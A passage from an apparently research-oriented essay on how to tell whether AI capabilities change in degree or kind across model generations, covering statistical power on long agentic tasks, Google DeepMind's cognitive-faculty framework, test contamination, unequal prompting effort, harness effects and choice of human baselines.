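| Similar starts, different ends | Continue one checkpoint many times with the data in different orders | Impossible without control of training |
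| Larger effects of disturbance, slower recovery | Train briefly on other text, then measure the damage and the time to recover | Impossible without control of training |
| More variable behaviour | Repeat the same questions at every checkpoint | Possible at each release, but not in between |

Zhao and colleagues formally tested one of the two-cluster results from their random-seed experiments. For the Qwen copies trained with 10% exam questions, a single cluster was very unlikely (p < 0.001), even when they measured loss. They didn't test for hysteresis, because each copy trained on one fixed share of exam questions. A follow-up could take copies that succeeded at 20%, lower the share to 5%, and see whether they stayed in the high cluster. Each stage would have to last until scores stopped changing, or slow forgetting would look like hysteresis. In *On the validity of simulating stagewise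 development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar had already applied tests from catastrophe theory to small networks learning balance-scale problems.

Commercial models are also hard to use as evidence because the theory applies only when the cause changes gradually, and a company that adds reinforcement learning to its training changes the cause abruptly. There may still be a break between generations, but we couldn't infer from it that a gradual increase in size or data had pushed the model over a threshold. Clusters of tasks, like those in GPT-5's results on METR's suite, can't replace clusters of models, because they mainly show that the tasks differ.

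### How many long tasks are enough?

Some tests on commercial models could still be informative if they were larger. Suppose one hypothesis predicts 6% success on very long tasks and another predicts 25%, as constant and falling hazard rates did for tasks four times as long as an agent's 50% horizon. If the tasks are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n tasks is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

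where p is the success rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks succeed. With 40 tasks, the expected number of successes is 2.4 under the first hypothesis and 10 under the second, so a sensible rule is to favour the second if there are seven or more.

| Number of long tasks | Successes needed to favour 25% | Chance of this if the rate is 6% | Chance of this if the rate is 25% |
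|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3% | 37% |
| 20 | 4 | 3% | 77% |
| 40 | 7 | 1% | 90% |

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer. With five tasks, this rule would miss a true success rate of 25% almost two times in three. A model with that rate would fail all five tasks 24% of the time, and a model with the lower rate would do so 73% of the time, so even failing all five would be weak evidence for the lower rate.

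Running the same five tasks eight times each produces 40 results, but they aren't worth 40 tasks, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. If r is the correlation between attempts at the same task, 40 such results are worth about

40 / (1 + 7r)

independent tasks. That is about nine if r is 0.5, and five if the model always gets the same result.

Adding more long tasks would take a lot of human time. Timing three people on each of 40 tasks that take 16 hours would require 1,920 hours, or about one person's working year, even if nobody fails. The result would also be ambiguous, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a 25% success rate without any fall in the hazard rate. To rule this out, researchers would need to choose tasks of similar difficulty per hour, which is much harder than counting successes.

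### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most ambitious plan for comparing models with people. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Executive functions include goal maintenance, planning, inhibition, flexibility, conflict resolution and working memory. Cognitive control also spans other faculties, since the framework puts ignoring distracting sights under attention and correcting one's own errors under metacognition.

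Burnell and colleagues want several private tasks for each faculty, in different formats, with an independent body to check the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

This design could show that models fall short of people at inhibition, for example, but not that they differ in kind. The framework deliberately covers only what a system can do, not how, so a person and a model with entirely different mechanisms could get the same profile. Percentiles also hide progress at the extremes. When Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave an adult intelligence test to models from 2023 and 2024, verbal and working-memory scores were mostly around the 98th percentile or higher, and nearly all the visual reasoning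 scores were below the first. Models could improve for several generations and still score below the first percentile.

The framework paper contains only hypothetical profiles. Burnell and colleagues announced a public contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the greatest shortage of them, including executive functions and metacognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon reports winning the prize for executive functions with a set of simple games whose goals or rules change partway through.

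In the farming games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. Five human testers found the games trivial. In one game, Claude Haiku reported that it had made a critical mistake by starting a farm it could no longer finish in time, then wrote, "I must finish what I started," and kept building. This is a clear example of reporting an error without acting on it. However, to save money, the software awarded a win in the farming games as soon as a model switched to the right strategy, so those games don't test whether the model would have kept to it. The entrant reports that models that switched almost always went on to win.

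Galatzer-Levy, who also worked on the framework, has produced the closest thing to results across generations, though the study didn't use the framework's protocol. It tested six Gemini models on nine new tests with 428 questions. The researchers report progressively larger gains, but their sequence alternates between Flash models and the larger Pro models. The gains are steadier when Flash models are compared only with each other. The odds of a correct answer were 5.4 times higher for 2.5 Flash than for 1.5 Flash, and 5.9 times higher for 3.0 Flash than for 2.5 Flash. If 1.5 Flash had a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, 2.5 Flash would have a 70% chance and 3.0 Flash a 93% chance. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the pooled figures hide large differences between tests. For example, the models improved little at spotting what was missing from a picture.

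### Training on the test

Burnell and colleagues want private tasks because many good tests are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it can look like progress. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions on a test and can solve half of the rest, it will score 65%. The next model, trained on more recent text, may have memorised more answers and so score higher without being better at solving the questions.

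Keeping questions private helps only for a while, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Software can generate new questions for every round, as it did for many of the tests by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, but the same software can also generate unlimited practice questions. To support a claim about unfamiliar tasks, a test therefore needs new types of task as well as new questions. A practical check is to keep a few types of task in reserve and use each only once.

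### Unequal effort

A model's score also depends on how hard testers try to get good performance from it, which researchers call *elicitation*. If scores vary across prompt wordings with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the best of 20 wordings will score about 9 points above the average one. Someone who tries 20 wordings on a new model and only one on an old model will then find an improvement of about 9 points even if the two are equally good. zxsimon suggests reporting results over a range of prompts. If testers use the best prompt instead, they should try the same number for every model and choose the best one using questions that don't count toward the final score.

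Equal effort may still be unfair to weaker models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares easier and harder ways of testing the same ability. One test uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair costs $10 more than a coat and together they cost $13, the tempting price for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In the harder format, the model has to write the answer. In the easier one, the researchers only check which of the two prices the model gives a higher probability. Across the tests, the harder format lowered scores, especially for smaller models and those with less training.

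This could create a false break between generations. If an ability rises from 60% to 70%, but the format lowers the older model's score by 30 points and the newer model's by only 5, the measured scores will be 30% and 65%. Hu and Frank tested open models of different sizes, not successive commercial releases, but either comparison should use at least two formats to check whether the jump appears in each.

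An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, because its parts are increasingly hard to separate. That makes sense for judging a product, but it can't show whether the model itself has changed. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) also favours testing whole systems, but recommends repeated runs and records that show whether a change came from the model, the software or the tools. Where possible, researchers should run old and new models in both old and new software. Suppose the old model succeeds on 30% of tasks in the old software and 45% in the new, while the new model succeeds on 40% and 70%. Comparing the two complete systems would show a gain of 40 points, but changing only the model in the old software would show a gain of 10.

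### Which people?

"Human level" can mean very different things. METR times professionals, while Burnell and colleagues propose testing a cross-section of educated adults. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no prior training can solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This shows that each puzzle is solvable, but not that most people can solve it.

A small group of testers leaves the success rate uncertain even when everyone succeeds. If all five testers win a game, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. If all 11 win, it could be as low as 76%. Five testers are enough to show that a game isn't absurdly difficult, but placing a model at the first percentile of human performance would take hundreds.

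An average human score is not enough to establish a difference in kind. People would have to do the same task as the models at several lengths and with several amounts of distraction, so that researchers could compare how performance declines. For long Stroop lists, for instance, this means testing people on the same images the models saw, with five, ten, twenty and forty words. If people and models declined in the same way but people started higher, the result would favour a difference in degree, even if the averages were far apart.
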